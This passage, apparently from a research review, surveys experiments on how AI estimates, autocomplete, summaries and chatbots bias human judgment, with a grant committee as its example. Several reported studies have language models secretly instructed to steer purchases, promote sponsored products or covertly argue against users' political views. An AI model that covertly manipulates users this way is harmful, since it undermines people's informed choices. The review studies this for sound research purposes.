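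Collins goes further and argues that people usually give good algorithms too little weight. He reanalyzed data from a 2018 experiment by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues, in which some people could change an algorithm's forecasts. In one group the changes made no difference to accuracy, and in another they made the forecasts worse. He also cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies, in which humans and AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone. Too little trust in good systems and too much trust in bad ones would explain that finding equally well. Collins's argument is persuasive for statistical forecasts, where the algorithm's record is known, but less so when a city committee has no such record to go by.

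An experiment that gives people only wrong advice can't distinguish bias from good judgment, because it measures how much relying on the AI hurts them when it is wrong but not how much it helps when it is right. Researchers can identify bias more clearly by using a number that participants know is random, since any movement toward it is a mistake. They can also vary the AI's accuracy, let participants see the variation, and check whether their trust rises and falls with it.

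Someone who reads an application and the AI's estimate has the same information whichever comes first, so if changing the order changes the final answer, the order itself must be responsible. But this doesn't show which order is better, because people can also give too much weight to their own first answer.

An experiment with COMPAS, a risk score that many US state courts use, shows why these distinctions matter. Online participants rated the risk that each of 40 defendants would commit another crime. The researchers lowered the real scores by up to three points for one group and raised them by up to three for the other. The first group's ratings averaged 3.88 on a ten-point scale, and the second group's averaged 5.96. Since the scores shown to the two groups differed by at most six points, the anchoring index was at least 0.35. Both groups rated the same defendants, so the altered scores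 must have caused the difference. But participants didn't know about the changes, so relying on the scores wasn't necessarily unreasonable.

In a companion experiment, 225 people predicted whether the defendants would reoffend. COMPAS was right 65 percent of the time. People were right 54.2 percent of the time without seeing its real scores and 51.0 percent of the time when they saw them, a difference that could be due to chance. A written warning that the scores might be biased against minorities made no clear difference either. Seeing the scores didn't improve people's predictions, even though altered scores could shift their ratings considerably.

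### AI-first and human-first work

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) is an early comparison of the two orders among experts. Nineteen veterinary radiologists examined X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings, such as signs of disease. Eleven saw the AI's answers with each X-ray. The other eight recorded their own diagnosis first, then saw the AI's answers and could revise their diagnosis.

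| | AI-first | Human-first |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the AI's | 91% | 89% |
| Share of AI-flagged findings that radiologists also identified | 71% | 65% |
| Overall accuracy | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy on clearer findings when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on clearer findings when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Median time per X-ray | 152 seconds | 139 seconds |

The difference in overall agreement looks tiny partly because most dogs had only a few of the 33 findings, so the AI and the radiologists both usually answered "absent". The difference was larger for findings that the AI flagged as present. The "clearer" findings in the table are the ones radiologists were least likely to disagree about.

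The AI gave a confidence level for each finding and added a red flag when this reached 60 percent, which allowed a sharper test. AI-first radiologists identified 20 percent of the findings just below this cutoff and 48 percent of those just above it, compared with 25 and 40 percent in the human-first group. A small difference in the AI's confidence therefore had a much larger effect when it triggered a flag, especially on radiologists who saw the flag from the start. A shortlist of ten creates a similar cutoff between the tenth and eleventh proposals, even if they are almost equally good.

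Seeing the AI's answer first made little difference to the radiologists' overall accuracy. Those who saw it first did slightly better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, and these effects nearly canceled out. The AI alone was 94 percent accurate, better than either group.

Recording a diagnosis first also had a drawback. The human-first radiologists changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers. Those 70 were about 5 percent of the answers on which they had disagreed with the AI. The AI was more accurate than they were, so they would probably have done better to change more.

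In experiments reported in *When Can AI Reduce Individuals' Anchoring Bias and Enhance Decision Accuracy?*, Lee, Woo and colleagues had participants rate companies' credit before seeing advice from a more accurate AI. Participants were more likely to revise their ratings when the AI's were far from their own, but they still anchored strongly on their first estimates. They relied less on those estimates when they could also see the company's rating from the previous year. A committee member who writes down an estimate of $40,000 before seeing the AI's estimate of $80,000 is protected from the AI's mistakes, but may also stick to a bad estimate.

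Fogliato and colleagues expected the human-first procedure to take longer but didn't find that it did. However, the study was small and some radiologists took about six times as long as others, so it could easily have missed a real difference. The AI-first group found the AI more useful and more often wanted a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. The AI's effect on agreement came mostly from findings that were not critical to the animal's health. People may check more carefully when a mistake would be serious, but the researchers added the comparison between critical and non-critical findings only after seeing their main results.

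Earlier studies of non-experts gave mixed results. Green and Chen found a small gain in accuracy when people made their own prediction first, and Buçinca and colleagues found less reliance on wrong advice. An experiment by Fogliato and other colleagues found no difference.

### A first judgment may not survive the advice

Two larger experiments help explain this mixed record. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 people in Spain to judge the guilt of defendants in three criminal cases. The testimony in each case pointed clearly one way. A supposed AI system gave answers that matched the testimony in the first two cases and contradicted it in the third. Half the participants judged each case before seeing the system's answer, and half judged it afterward.

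In the third case, where the system was wrong, 66 percent of the human-first group judged correctly before seeing its answer, compared with 37 percent of the AI-first group, who had already seen it. In the two cases where the system was right, the AI-first group did better. Among them, 63 percent got both cases right, compared with 35 percent of the human-first group before seeing its answers.

The human-first group then saw the system's answer and could confirm or change it. In the third case, their accuracy fell from 66 to 43 percent. The AI-first group scored 34 percent at the equivalent step, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. So most of the benefit of judging first disappeared once people saw the wrong advice.

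Participants could rate the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. After seeing the AI's wrong answer, only 10 of the 74 people in the human-first group adopted it, while 32 gave the correct answer and 32 chose "medium". Agudo and colleagues count "medium" as inaccurate, and given the testimony, it was. But becoming less certain is a reasonable response when someone thinks a defendant is innocent and a system they have no special reason to distrust disagrees. The result shows that late advice can undo a good first judgment, but it doesn't show that people who changed their minds were reasoning badly.

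A second experiment, with 260 participants and nine cases, measured people's own judgments on a more precise scale from 0 to 100. When the testimony pointed to innocence and the system wrongly suggested guilt, people who had not yet seen the system's answer rated guilt at 18 on average, compared with 28 for people who had seen it. When the system wrongly suggested innocence, the ratings were 80 and 71. Correct advice no longer made a significant difference. After both groups had seen the wrong advice, 31 percent of the human-first group and 30 percent of the AI-first group were accurate in all three cases where the system was wrong.

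This suggests that recording people's judgments before they see the AI's answer protects the record of what they thought much better than it protects their final decision. A committee that later discards those first judgments may lose most of the benefit.

Participants rejected the wrong advice more often than officials seem to reject the advice of a real system. Agudo and colleagues modeled their task on RisCanvi, which predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend, and they cite a finding that officials disagree with it only 3.2 percent of the time. The low rate might reflect deference, but nobody knows what the officials would have decided without RisCanvi.

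*Anchor-In-The-Loop* (Suffel, 2026), a paper for the European Conference on Information Systems, describes an aviation-based laboratory study that could show whether the order still matters once people have some experience with a system. Participants make repeated forecasts in either AI-first or human-first order, with or without warnings about the AI's accuracy. The paper presents work in progress and reports no results.

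### Experts in a hurry

Committee members often read a long analysis shortly before a meeting, so it matters whether hurried people rely more on AI. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stuck on Suggestions*. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images of tissue. At least two weeks later, the experts repeated the task on the same images with an AI estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images had a ten-second countdown.

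The AI improved accuracy overall. The average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Rosbach and colleagues also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25 percent, the minimum for a certain DNA test. By that standard, experts replaced a correct answer with the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 cases, or about 7 percent, and a wrong answer with the AI's correct one in 29.

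The average weight of advice was 0.51. It was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a difference too large to be a likely result of chance. But these figures probably overstate the AI's influence. No group judged the images a second time without AI, so the study can't separate the effect of the advice from ordinary inconsistency between two sessions. The researchers also used a version of the measure that ignores the direction of movement:

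weight = |final − first| ÷ (|final − AI| + |final − first|)

Suppose an expert first says 40, then sees an AI estimate of 80 and says 30. The expert has moved away from the AI's estimate, and the usual formula gives −0.25. This version gives 10 ÷ (50 + 10), or 0.17. Because the score can never be negative, random changes of mind raise the average. That average therefore can't be compared with the averages of 0.38 to 0.44 in the city manager game.

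A separate statistical analysis did take direction into account, and gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.44 and the expert's own first estimate 0.55. Even 0.44 may overstate the AI's influence, because a careful second look at an image would bring some experts closer to an accurate AI estimate even if they never saw that estimate.

The countdown's effect also has more than one explanation. Hurried experts may have relied on the AI to save effort. But the countdown made their unaided estimates less accurate, and by the statistical rule above, people should give the AI more weight when their own estimates get worse. Less consistent estimates would also raise this version of the score even if the AI had no more influence. There is some sign of harm, though. When experts adopted the AI's wrong answer, their average error was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, although there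 were only 19 such cases in each condition.

Other evidence on time is mixed. Röseler and colleagues found no effect of time limits on ordinary anchoring. In the student prediction experiment, workers with more time disagreed more often with the AI's reversed predictions, but Collins notes that the result was barely significant. The type of task may explain some of the conflict. An extra minute does little for someone who doesn't know how long a river is, but it lets a pathologist examine more cells. Extra time may therefore help committee members more if they can use it to open the applications.

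More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that this could mean experienced pathologists resist bad advice or that they ignore good advice.

### From one number to a policy paper

In the experiments on order, researchers could mark people's answers as right or wrong. The standard was sometimes unreliable, since the "correct" X-ray findings were those that at least half of a panel of radiologists had identified, and the panel's members often disagreed. But nobody can mark the decision on the youth centre even in this way. If the committee funds it, members never find out what the money would have achieved elsewhere, and people can reasonably disagree about what counts as success. Members therefore can't learn from results how much to trust the AI. A researcher could still give different committees different analyses and measure how far their decisions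 diverge, but would have no standard for judging whether any had moved too far.

Anchoring seems to affect people even when there is no correct answer, as when jurors award damages. In the studies that Bystranowski and colleagues pooled, the sum a plaintiff demanded had an effect of 0.82 standard deviations on the award, compared with no number. They also cite research in which a higher demand raised the award without changing how badly people thought the plaintiff had suffered, which suggests that jurors don't simply treat the demand as evidence of harm. An AI system's suggested grant could well affect a committee in the same way.

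The AI's influence is harder to measure when it supplies several pages of analysis. Suppose a member would have worried about the youth centre's lease but, after reading the summary, talks only about attendance. The summary has changed the member's thinking, but researchers have no first and final numbers from which to calculate how much weight the member gave it. Members also can't easily record a first judgment on forty applications they haven't read, or on a consideration that hasn't occurred to them.

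The experts in these studies could look at the X-ray or tissue while they considered the AI's answer. Committee members who rely on a summary see the evidence only as the AI has selected and described it, so they may be less likely to notice a mistake. But unlike a bare number, a written analysis gives reasons, and a bad reason can alert members to a bad estimate.

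## Experiments on wording, selection and omission in AI-written text

A text can bias a decision even if it contains no wrong numbers and nothing that readers recognize as an argument. Researchers usually test this by instructing a language model to favor one side, then comparing its users with people who had a neutral version or no AI. The experiments therefore show how slanted text affects people, but not how often ordinary AI text is slanted.

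### Suggestions that finish a sentence

In an early study of writing assistants, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. They gave some participants an assistant set up to argue for one side. The assistant affected both what these participants wrote and the views they reported in a survey afterward.

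Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues published a larger test in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes its two experiments, which had 2,582 participants in all. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized testing. One group wrote unaided. Another saw AI-suggested phrases in favor of testing as they typed, and could accept them with the tab key. A third read the AI's arguments as a list before writing.

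On a five-point scale, people who saw the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than people who wrote unaided. The list had a weaker effect, so the information in the suggestions can't fully explain the shift. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30 percent who accepted no suggestions. That finding is less secure because people chose whether to accept suggestions, and those who accepted none may have differed from the rest to begin with.

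The second experiment recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who saw biased suggestions shifted toward the AI's position, while the control group did not shift. The bias was fairly obvious. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view", and the AI completed the sentence with an argument that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. Yet about three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that the assistant had influenced them.

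Warning participants about the bias, either before they wrote or immediately afterward, didn't help. Both groups shifted as much as people who weren't warned. By contrast, *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* reports that a warning did help in a task where people classified tissue samples by their proportion of dark or light cells. The results may differ because someone who distrusts the AI can look at the cells again, while an essay on the death penalty has no answer to check, though the two tasks also differ in many other ways.

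Nobody knows exactly why the suggestions changed people's minds. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, or infer their opinions from it. Alternatively, one side's arguments may come to mind more easily. The first two explanations would apply mainly to a committee member who drafts comments with an AI assistant, but the third could apply to anyone who reads an AI summary. The experiments measured only short-term effects.

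### Summaries that readers say they distrust

Most committee members read the first analysis and write little themselves. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) tested the effect of reading AI summaries on 2,004 people, who saw mock search results on four debated topics. Some pages included an AI summary that stressed benefits, others had one that stressed harms, and the control pages had none. People who read a summary reported attitudes, intentions and policy preferences closer to its position than the control group did.

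Readers may not realize how much a summary has affected them. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants saw AI summaries alongside reviews by other users. They mostly expressed skepticism about the summaries and ranked them below the reviews. But the summary was the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked it first, and it often influenced people who had marked it as unhelpful. Telling such readers to be skeptical may not help much, because they already are. Committee members would probably also understate a summary's influence if asked whether it had swayed them.

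### Steering a choice between products

Shopping experiments measure choices as well as opinions. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024), 528 people in the UK chatted with a shopping assistant about two Haruki Murakami novels and then said which they would buy. The assistant ran on GPT-4, then one of the most advanced models, and was instructed to subtly promote one randomly chosen novel without lying.

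The researchers estimate that 36 percent of participants would have switched books if the assistant had promoted the other one. The study had no neutral assistant for comparison, but if steering worked equally well in both directions, it changed about 18 percent of choices relative to neutral advice. The title's "without detection" is too strong, since 61 percent of participants noticed the steering, though it still had a significant effect on those who did. The purchase was hypothetical and the books were deliberately similar, so many participants probably had no strong preference.

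*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) let people choose an e-book that they would actually receive. The researchers secretly designated a random fifth of the catalog as sponsored. One group used a search page that ranked sponsored books near the top, a second used a chatbot that listed them first but described them neutrally, and a third used a chatbot that tried to persuade people to choose them. This design can separate the effect of order from that of persuasive wording. According to a summary by Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, persuasive chatbots led more people to choose sponsored products, and disclosing the sponsorship did not significantly reduce the effect.

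Greubel and colleagues tested a choice that is easier to judge right or wrong than a choice of novel. Participants chose between two funds that tracked the same imaginary stock index. Given the amount each participant invested, the fees made one fund pay more than the other whatever the market did, but this was not obvious. Compared with no advice, the share of participants choosing the better fund rose by 23.6 percentage points when a chatbot promoted it and fell by 29.3 points when the chatbot promoted the worse fund.

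Telling some participants that the chatbot came from a bank with a financial interest in their choice made no clear difference. The bank's chatbot also steered people more effectively than human amateurs paid on commission, by 9.9 points toward the better fund and 13.6 points toward the worse one. Comparing two grant budgets can be as hard as comparing two sets of fees, so committee members may similarly depend on whoever does it for them.

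### Which arguments survive rewriting

A first analysis may pass through several AI systems. For example, one might condense the applications, another combine the results and a third shorten the document for the agenda. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, studied an extreme case, in which Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash rewrote a text 100 times in a row. At each step the model received only the previous version and an instruction to share the important parts.

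One text discussed whether to allow apartment buildings in areas reserved for single-family homes. It contained two arguments for the change and two against:

| | Strong argument | Weak argument |
|---|---|---|
| For | Housing would become more affordable | Denser housing would reduce emissions |
| Against | Traffic and the neighborhood's character would suffer | Residents would lose local control |

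Another text gave four arguments about whether a university should host a controversial speaker. The researchers labelled arguments "strong" or "weak" based on earlier research into which arguments people find persuasive, and checked the labels with a language model. They ran 100 chains for each text and counted how many of each argument's eight main concepts remained at the end.

On average, 25 percent of the concepts in strong arguments survived, compared with 14 percent in weak ones. Survival was about equal for arguments for and against, at 19 and 20 percent, so the rewriting did not favor either side overall. Strong arguments had little or no advantage when each argument went through a chain alone. Competition reduced survival by 15 percentage points for weak arguments and only 3 for strong ones, but the comparison included just eight arguments, so this difference could be due to chance.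 If the pattern holds, a valid but dull point about the youth centre's lease is most likely to be lost when it appears alongside livelier arguments.

A news story about a city's plan to renovate its libraries lost about two-thirds of its 26 tracked details, mostly in the first 20 rewrites. The city's name always survived, but quotations and expressions of uncertainty usually vanished. In a text that presented three perspectives on data privacy, fewer than one survived on average.

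Ghafouri and Ferrara then recruited about 200 people for each type of text and showed them either the original or a final version. Only 1 percent of people who read the final library story could identify the council member who had opposed the plan. Even so, readers of the final version supported the plan about as much as readers of the original. For the speaker text, ratings of how fairly it treated both sides were 6.5 on a seven-point scale for the original and 4.5 for the final version. Average support for hosting the speaker was nearly the same in both groups, but readers of the final version were less confident in their views and considered safety more important.

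People noticed that a text had become less balanced, and their average opinion barely moved. Opinion may have moved so little because the rewriting removed arguments from both sides. A chain of rewrites that removed only objections might have changed more minds. The experiment used one model, an instruction that invited cuts, and far more rewrites than a committee paper would get. But most of the loss came early, so a shorter chain could still remove a lot.

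### Options added and options left out

An AI system can also weaken a framing. *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), a trial by the Behavioural Insights Team, gave 3,793 British and American adults a series of choices that often mislead people. One group had no chatbot, a second could choose to consult one, and a third had to send it at least one message before answering. For a fourth group, the chatbot asked questions to make people reflect and did not give answers.

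The clearest effects came from the group that had to consult the ordinary chatbot.

| Test | Effect without a chatbot | Effect when people had to consult it |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in people keeping a worse meeting room after paying $300 for it instead of $30 | 29 points | 16 points |
| Increase in people choosing a less reliable route after one bad trip on the better one | 32 points | 10 points |
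| Drop in people choosing a cheap magazine subscription after a decoy joined the list | 10 points | 30 points |

The chatbot also greatly reduced anchoring in a question about the number of US births per day, perhaps just by telling people roughly the right answer.

The decoy test is the most relevant to a first analysis because it changes the set of options. People could choose between online access for $59 and print plus online access for $125. Half also saw a decoy, print alone for $125. Nobody should want the decoy, but it can make the other $125 subscription look like a bargain.

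BIT tried out the chatbot and found a likely explanation for the larger effect. Without the decoy, the chatbot sometimes warned that the expensive subscription was a pricing trick, which pushed people toward the cheap one. With the decoy, it correctly explained that the extra option was there to make the $125 bundle look good, but still recommended the bundle, reinforcing the bias it had just described.

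These results are uncertain because using the chatbot took time and many people gave up. Among people who started, 70 percent of those who had to consult a chatbot finished, compared with 94 percent of those without one. Under worst-case assumptions about the people who left, some of the effects could shrink a lot or reverse. The chatbot's help also didn't seem to last, since the groups showed no significant differences when they later faced similar choices without it.

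BIT added an option to a list. Experiments that remove an option from an AI summary and test human readers seem to be very rare, and the closest work uses simulated people. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) examined how an assistant's stored record of a user's preferences can lead it to leave out information critical to a decision. A second language model, playing a user without expertise, then made a plan based on the assistant's reply. Its plans were harmful 20 percent of the time in the comparison condition and at most 23 percent in the others, but the simulated user could fill gaps from its own knowledge. A committee member can't do that for a proposal they have never heard of. *Remembered as Brief* calls human readers "the open question".

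*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), another simulation, describes a less visible way for an option to drop out. A shopping assistant asks only about a feature on which the sponsored product does well. The customer answers truthfully and the assistant follows the answer, but it never learns that the customer cares more about another feature. An AI system could affect a committee's shortlist in the same way by asking members how much they care about jobs but never about culture.

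Some simple arithmetic shows when an omission matters. It is an illustration and not a published result, and it assumes that a restored proposal has the same chance as one that was listed from the start:

effect of an omission = chance of being chosen if listed × chance that nobody restores it

Suppose the youth centre would have a 30 percent chance of funding if shortlisted, and a 10 percent chance that someone would bring it back if it were left out. Leaving it out then lowers its chance of funding by 0.3 × 0.9, or 27 percentage points, which is similar to the effect of the chatbot that promoted the worse fund. Leaving out a proposal with almost no chance of funding has very little effect, and nearly all the proposals that the "la Caixa" Foundation's filter would have removed failed in the normal process too. The main unknown is how often people notice that a strong option is missing, which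 an experiment with human readers could measure.

### Open and hidden political persuasion

AI systems can be very persuasive when they argue openly for a position. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100. Participants then had a text conversation with an AI system or a human who argued for the position, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

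Compared with the control group, people who talked to the AI moved about 14 points toward the position. Elite competitive debaters moved people by 8 points and professional canvassers by 7. The AI was also more than three times as effective as canvassers at getting people to donate part of a £1 bonus to charity.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length, sent at human speed, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. Across groups, persuasiveness closely followed the number of checkable claims in a conversation, and inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones. This matters for written analysis because an AI system can easily fill several pages with claims that members have no time to check.

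Hidden persuasion in everyday use has been much weaker. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, recruited 3,160 registered voters from three US states to use a general-purpose chatbot. Participants used it normally for four weeks. The researchers then secretly instructed some participants' chatbots to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The others kept the normal chatbot. After eight weeks, some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly challenged their view.

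The hidden arguments moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, and the true effect could plausibly be zero. The open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the effects were 0.034 standard deviations for the hidden arguments and 0.36 for the open conversation.

One reason is that basic income came up in only about 3.4 percent of the conversations, even after the researchers added an economics story and suggested topics to create more openings. Of the people assigned to hidden persuasion, 40 percent never encountered it. Low exposure is only part of the explanation, though. Among people who received the arguments because of the instruction, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of only 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The hidden arguments were also brief.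 In a typical conversation that mentioned basic income, the sentences naming it totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

People who received the hidden treatment were slightly more likely to say the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that pushed harder would probably have more influence but would also be easier to catch.

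The comparison somewhat favors open persuasion because the researchers measured its effect immediately, whereas many of the hidden arguments were weeks old when their effect was measured. Among people who had an opportunity to hear about basic income in the previous 24 hours, the hidden treatment had a larger effect, at 0.099 standard deviations. That is still less than a third of the effect of open persuasion, and these people were not a random group.

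The experiment is good evidence that a chatbot can't easily change people's minds about a particular policy by slipping occasional remarks into everyday conversations. It doesn't show that hidden slant is harmless, because even a 1-point shift could decide a close election, and the result depends heavily on how rarely the subject came up.

### Why a briefing may be different

A committee briefing is entirely about the decision, and members have a reason to read it, so the low exposure that weakened the hidden arguments would mostly disappear. Velez and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment closer to this situation. They paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that gave either a balanced account or a more positive one.

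| What people experienced | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden arguments in ordinary use | 0.034 |
| An assigned discussion with a slanted chatbot, compared with a balanced one | 0.168 |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 |

The middle row concerns a different topic and comparison group, so the ranking is only approximate. But the ranking suggests that a slanted account influences people much more when they have to engage with the subject. About 60 percent of the effect remained three weeks later.

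When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading helps protect voters who hear an argument long before an election, but it does little for a committee that awards money the day after reading a briefing.

A committee member may also know nothing about an unfamiliar proposal, such as the youth centre, except what the summary contains. Most people, by contrast, have some views about work and welfare that bear on basic income, even if they rarely think about the policy itself. The evidence that ignorance increases AI influence is modest. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI outperformed human persuaders by 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. These figures measure the AI's lead over human persuaders, not its total effect.

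People may also be less guarded with an official document. Participants in the eight-week study knew they were in an experiment and might see persuasive material, whereas committee members usually expect a briefing to be neutral. In Jacobsen's survey experiment, research had the most influence when people thought it came from a nonpartisan organization.

Other differences could make a briefing less influential. Everyone on the committee receives the same document, so one member who knows about leases can spot a missing fact and tell the others, which can't happen in private chats. Members may also think harder because they will have to defend their votes. These experiments can't show which differences matter more, because almost all the participants read, chatted and decided alone.

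## Whether group debate undoes the first framing

When a committee receives a slanted briefing, debate could correct the slant, because members know different things and one of them may mention what the briefing left out. But members who have all read the same briefing may all make the same mistake, and hearing colleagues agree with them will probably make them surer of it.

### Shared errors

Suppose five members each estimate the youth centre's cost, and the committee settles on the average. Part of each member's error is their own, and part is common to everyone who read the same briefing. Averaging shrinks only the first part:

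committee's error² = shared error² + (individual error² ÷ number of members)

The figures in this table are invented, and "error" again means the typical size of the error.

| | Members estimate independently | Members read the same estimate first |
|---|---|---|
| Shared error | $0 | $15,000 |
| Individual error | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| One member's total error | $20,000 | $18,000 |
| Error of the five-member average | $8,900 | $15,700 |

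The shared estimate makes each member slightly more accurate and the committee much less accurate. It also halves the typical differences between members, so they seem to agree more. An experiment on people who decide alone would show only the small improvement. In this example, though, a briefing does improve the committee's average if the shared error is below about $7,700.

Discussion can correct a shared error only if someone says something the others don't know. Garold Stasser and William Titus began testing this in 1985 with "hidden profile" experiments. Every member of a group gets some facts about, say, several job candidates, and each member also gets a few facts that nobody else has. The shared facts favor one candidate, but all the facts together favor another. In a 2012 meta-analysis of 65 such studies, Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod found that these groups were eight times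 less likely to find the best option than groups in which everyone had all the facts. The groups with private facts spent most of their discussion on what everyone already knew. An AI summary is shared information, and a member who knows about the youth centre's lease holds a private fact.

### Mixed groups and competing frames

In 2003 the political scientists James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson tested whether conversation weakens framing. People read an article about campaign finance reform that emphasized either free speech or the power of special interests, and some of them then discussed the issue in small groups. The framing effect survived discussion in groups where everyone had read the same version, but disappeared in groups that included readers of both. A committee that receives a single briefing resembles the groups that had read only one version, unless its members bring other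 views of the proposal.

Druckman ran a larger experiment in 2004, with more than 550 people, using equivalent descriptions such as "95 percent employment" and "5 percent unemployment". The framing effect often disappeared when people heard the opposite description or talked in a group whose members had heard different ones. Where the effect persisted, it made people more confident in their preferences. So members' confidence after a meeting is poor evidence that the briefing's framing no longer influences them.

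Even when people hear both sides, one frame can influence them more than the other. Chong and Druckman (2007) gave people different combinations of arguments, which others had already rated for strength, about limiting urban growth or allowing an extremist group to hold a rally. An argument's strength mattered more than how often it was repeated, and competition between frames changed their influence without eliminating it. Strong opposing arguments tended to balance each other, but a weak argument did little against a strong one. A group member who has to improvise an objection to a polished briefing is therefore at a disadvantage, because the objection may be correct and still be the weaker frame.

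Like-minded groups can move further in the direction they already lean. David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie brought together 63 people from two Colorado cities to discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. Groups from liberal Boulder became more liberal, and groups from conservative Colorado Springs became more conservative. Within each group, opinions also became more alike, even when members answered anonymously. The study was small, but *The Lessons and Limitations of Experiments in Democratic Deliberation* (Gastil, 2018), a review of dozens of studies, likewise warns that a lack of diversity can prevent meaningful disagreement. The review also finds that discussion can improve people's understanding and judgment when the format addresses such problems.

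Practice in deliberation may also help a committee reframe an issue when its briefing starts from the wrong question. *Framing for Democracy* (Kadlec, Sprain and Carcasson, 2012) compared student groups with different amounts of experience in deliberation and found that the more experienced groups were better able to reframe an issue.

### Numbers in group discussion

Groups don't seem to avoid anchoring. In 1997, Glen Whyte and James Sebenius compared individual and group judgments and found that irrelevant numbers biased both about equally.

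Discussion can also push a figure further than averaging would. In a study published in 2000, Schkade, Sunstein and Daniel Kahneman had more than 3,000 people serve on over 500 mock juries. Each juror privately wrote down a punitive award before the jury deliberated. Juries systematically settled on more than their median juror had wanted, and their awards were less predictable than those of individual jurors. The researchers think it is easier to argue for a higher award than a lower one. Committees with a fixed budget may face the opposite pressure, so their figures may not move upward. Still, the result suggests that the simple average in the table above is optimistic, because discussion can enlarge a mistake that members share.

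### Ballot wording

Referendums offer a test outside the laboratory, because voters see an official description of a measure and may or may not hear anything else about it. In California the attorney general, an elected party politician, writes the label of up to 75 words that appears on the ballot for each citizens' initiative. The law requires an impartial label, and opponents can sue, but courts intervene only in clear cases. *Are Ballot Titles Biased?* (Elmendorf and Spencer, 2013) describes a 2012 measure that would have stopped unions and corporations from giving money directly to candidates. In the label, the attorney general described it as "restricting" union contributions, and a court replaced this with "prohibits". In another case, judges struck out "reforms" from a label that the legislature had written, because the word implies improvement.

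Readers are unreliable judges of slant. Elmendorf and Spencer gave students a neutral analysis of each ballot measure, then asked whether the attorney general's label for it was biased. Their answers correlated with whether they supported the measure. The researchers found no statistically significant sign that attorneys general had slanted labels for partisan reasons, although only about ten students rated each label. Committee members who complain that a briefing is slanted may similarly be reacting more to a recommendation they dislike than to the text.

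Wording can shift votes considerably when people have little other information. The Journalist's Resource describes an experiment by Jeff Hastings and Damon Cann in which 828 people voted on a same-sex marriage measure. About 39 percent supported it under the title "Eliminate the Right of Same-Sex Couples to Marry", and just over 50 percent under "Protect Marriage". In *Status Quo Bias in Ballot Wording*, Barber, Gordon and colleagues randomly varied the wording of five measures on minority rights to test people's preference for the status quo. This changed support by 5 to 8 percentage points, with the largest changes among the least informed people. A description of the fallback outcome could affect a committee similarly.

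Other information can greatly reduce the effect of framing. The political scientist Craig Burnett and a coauthor tested this in a survey experiment with about 6,100 people, published in 2015. It covered same-sex marriage and public funding of abortion, on which most people already have firm views. Changing a measure's description still changed votes, but much less among people who also saw which prominent interest groups had endorsed each side. The endorsements were short, so group members may not need a complete rival analysis to resist a slanted one, but they probably do need other information brought to their attention. In a smaller follow-up, only 6 percent of people opened a link to the measure's full text, though it was just below the summary.

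Burnett told The Daily Signal, in *Ballot Language Wars Reshape Major Referendums Before a Single Vote Is Cast*, that it is difficult to know when wording has changed the outcome of a real election. Before California's 2010 election, courts ordered changes to the descriptions of two propositions, but an administrative failure left the old wording in place in Fresno County alone, which allowed an unusually good comparison. Binder, Childers and Johnson (2015), in *Campaigns and the Mitigation of Framing Effects on Voting Behavior*, found that the wording affected votes on Proposition 22, a low-profile measure about tax revenue. The effect was smaller and statistically insignificant for Proposition 23, which sought to overturn the state's climate law and had set off a vigorous campaign.

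The evidence comes from one county and two measures, so differences between Fresno and the rest of California could explain part of this. But the pattern matches the survey experiments, and it is worrying for ordinary committee decisions, such as a grant to a youth centre, which rarely attract a campaign.

### Deliberative polls

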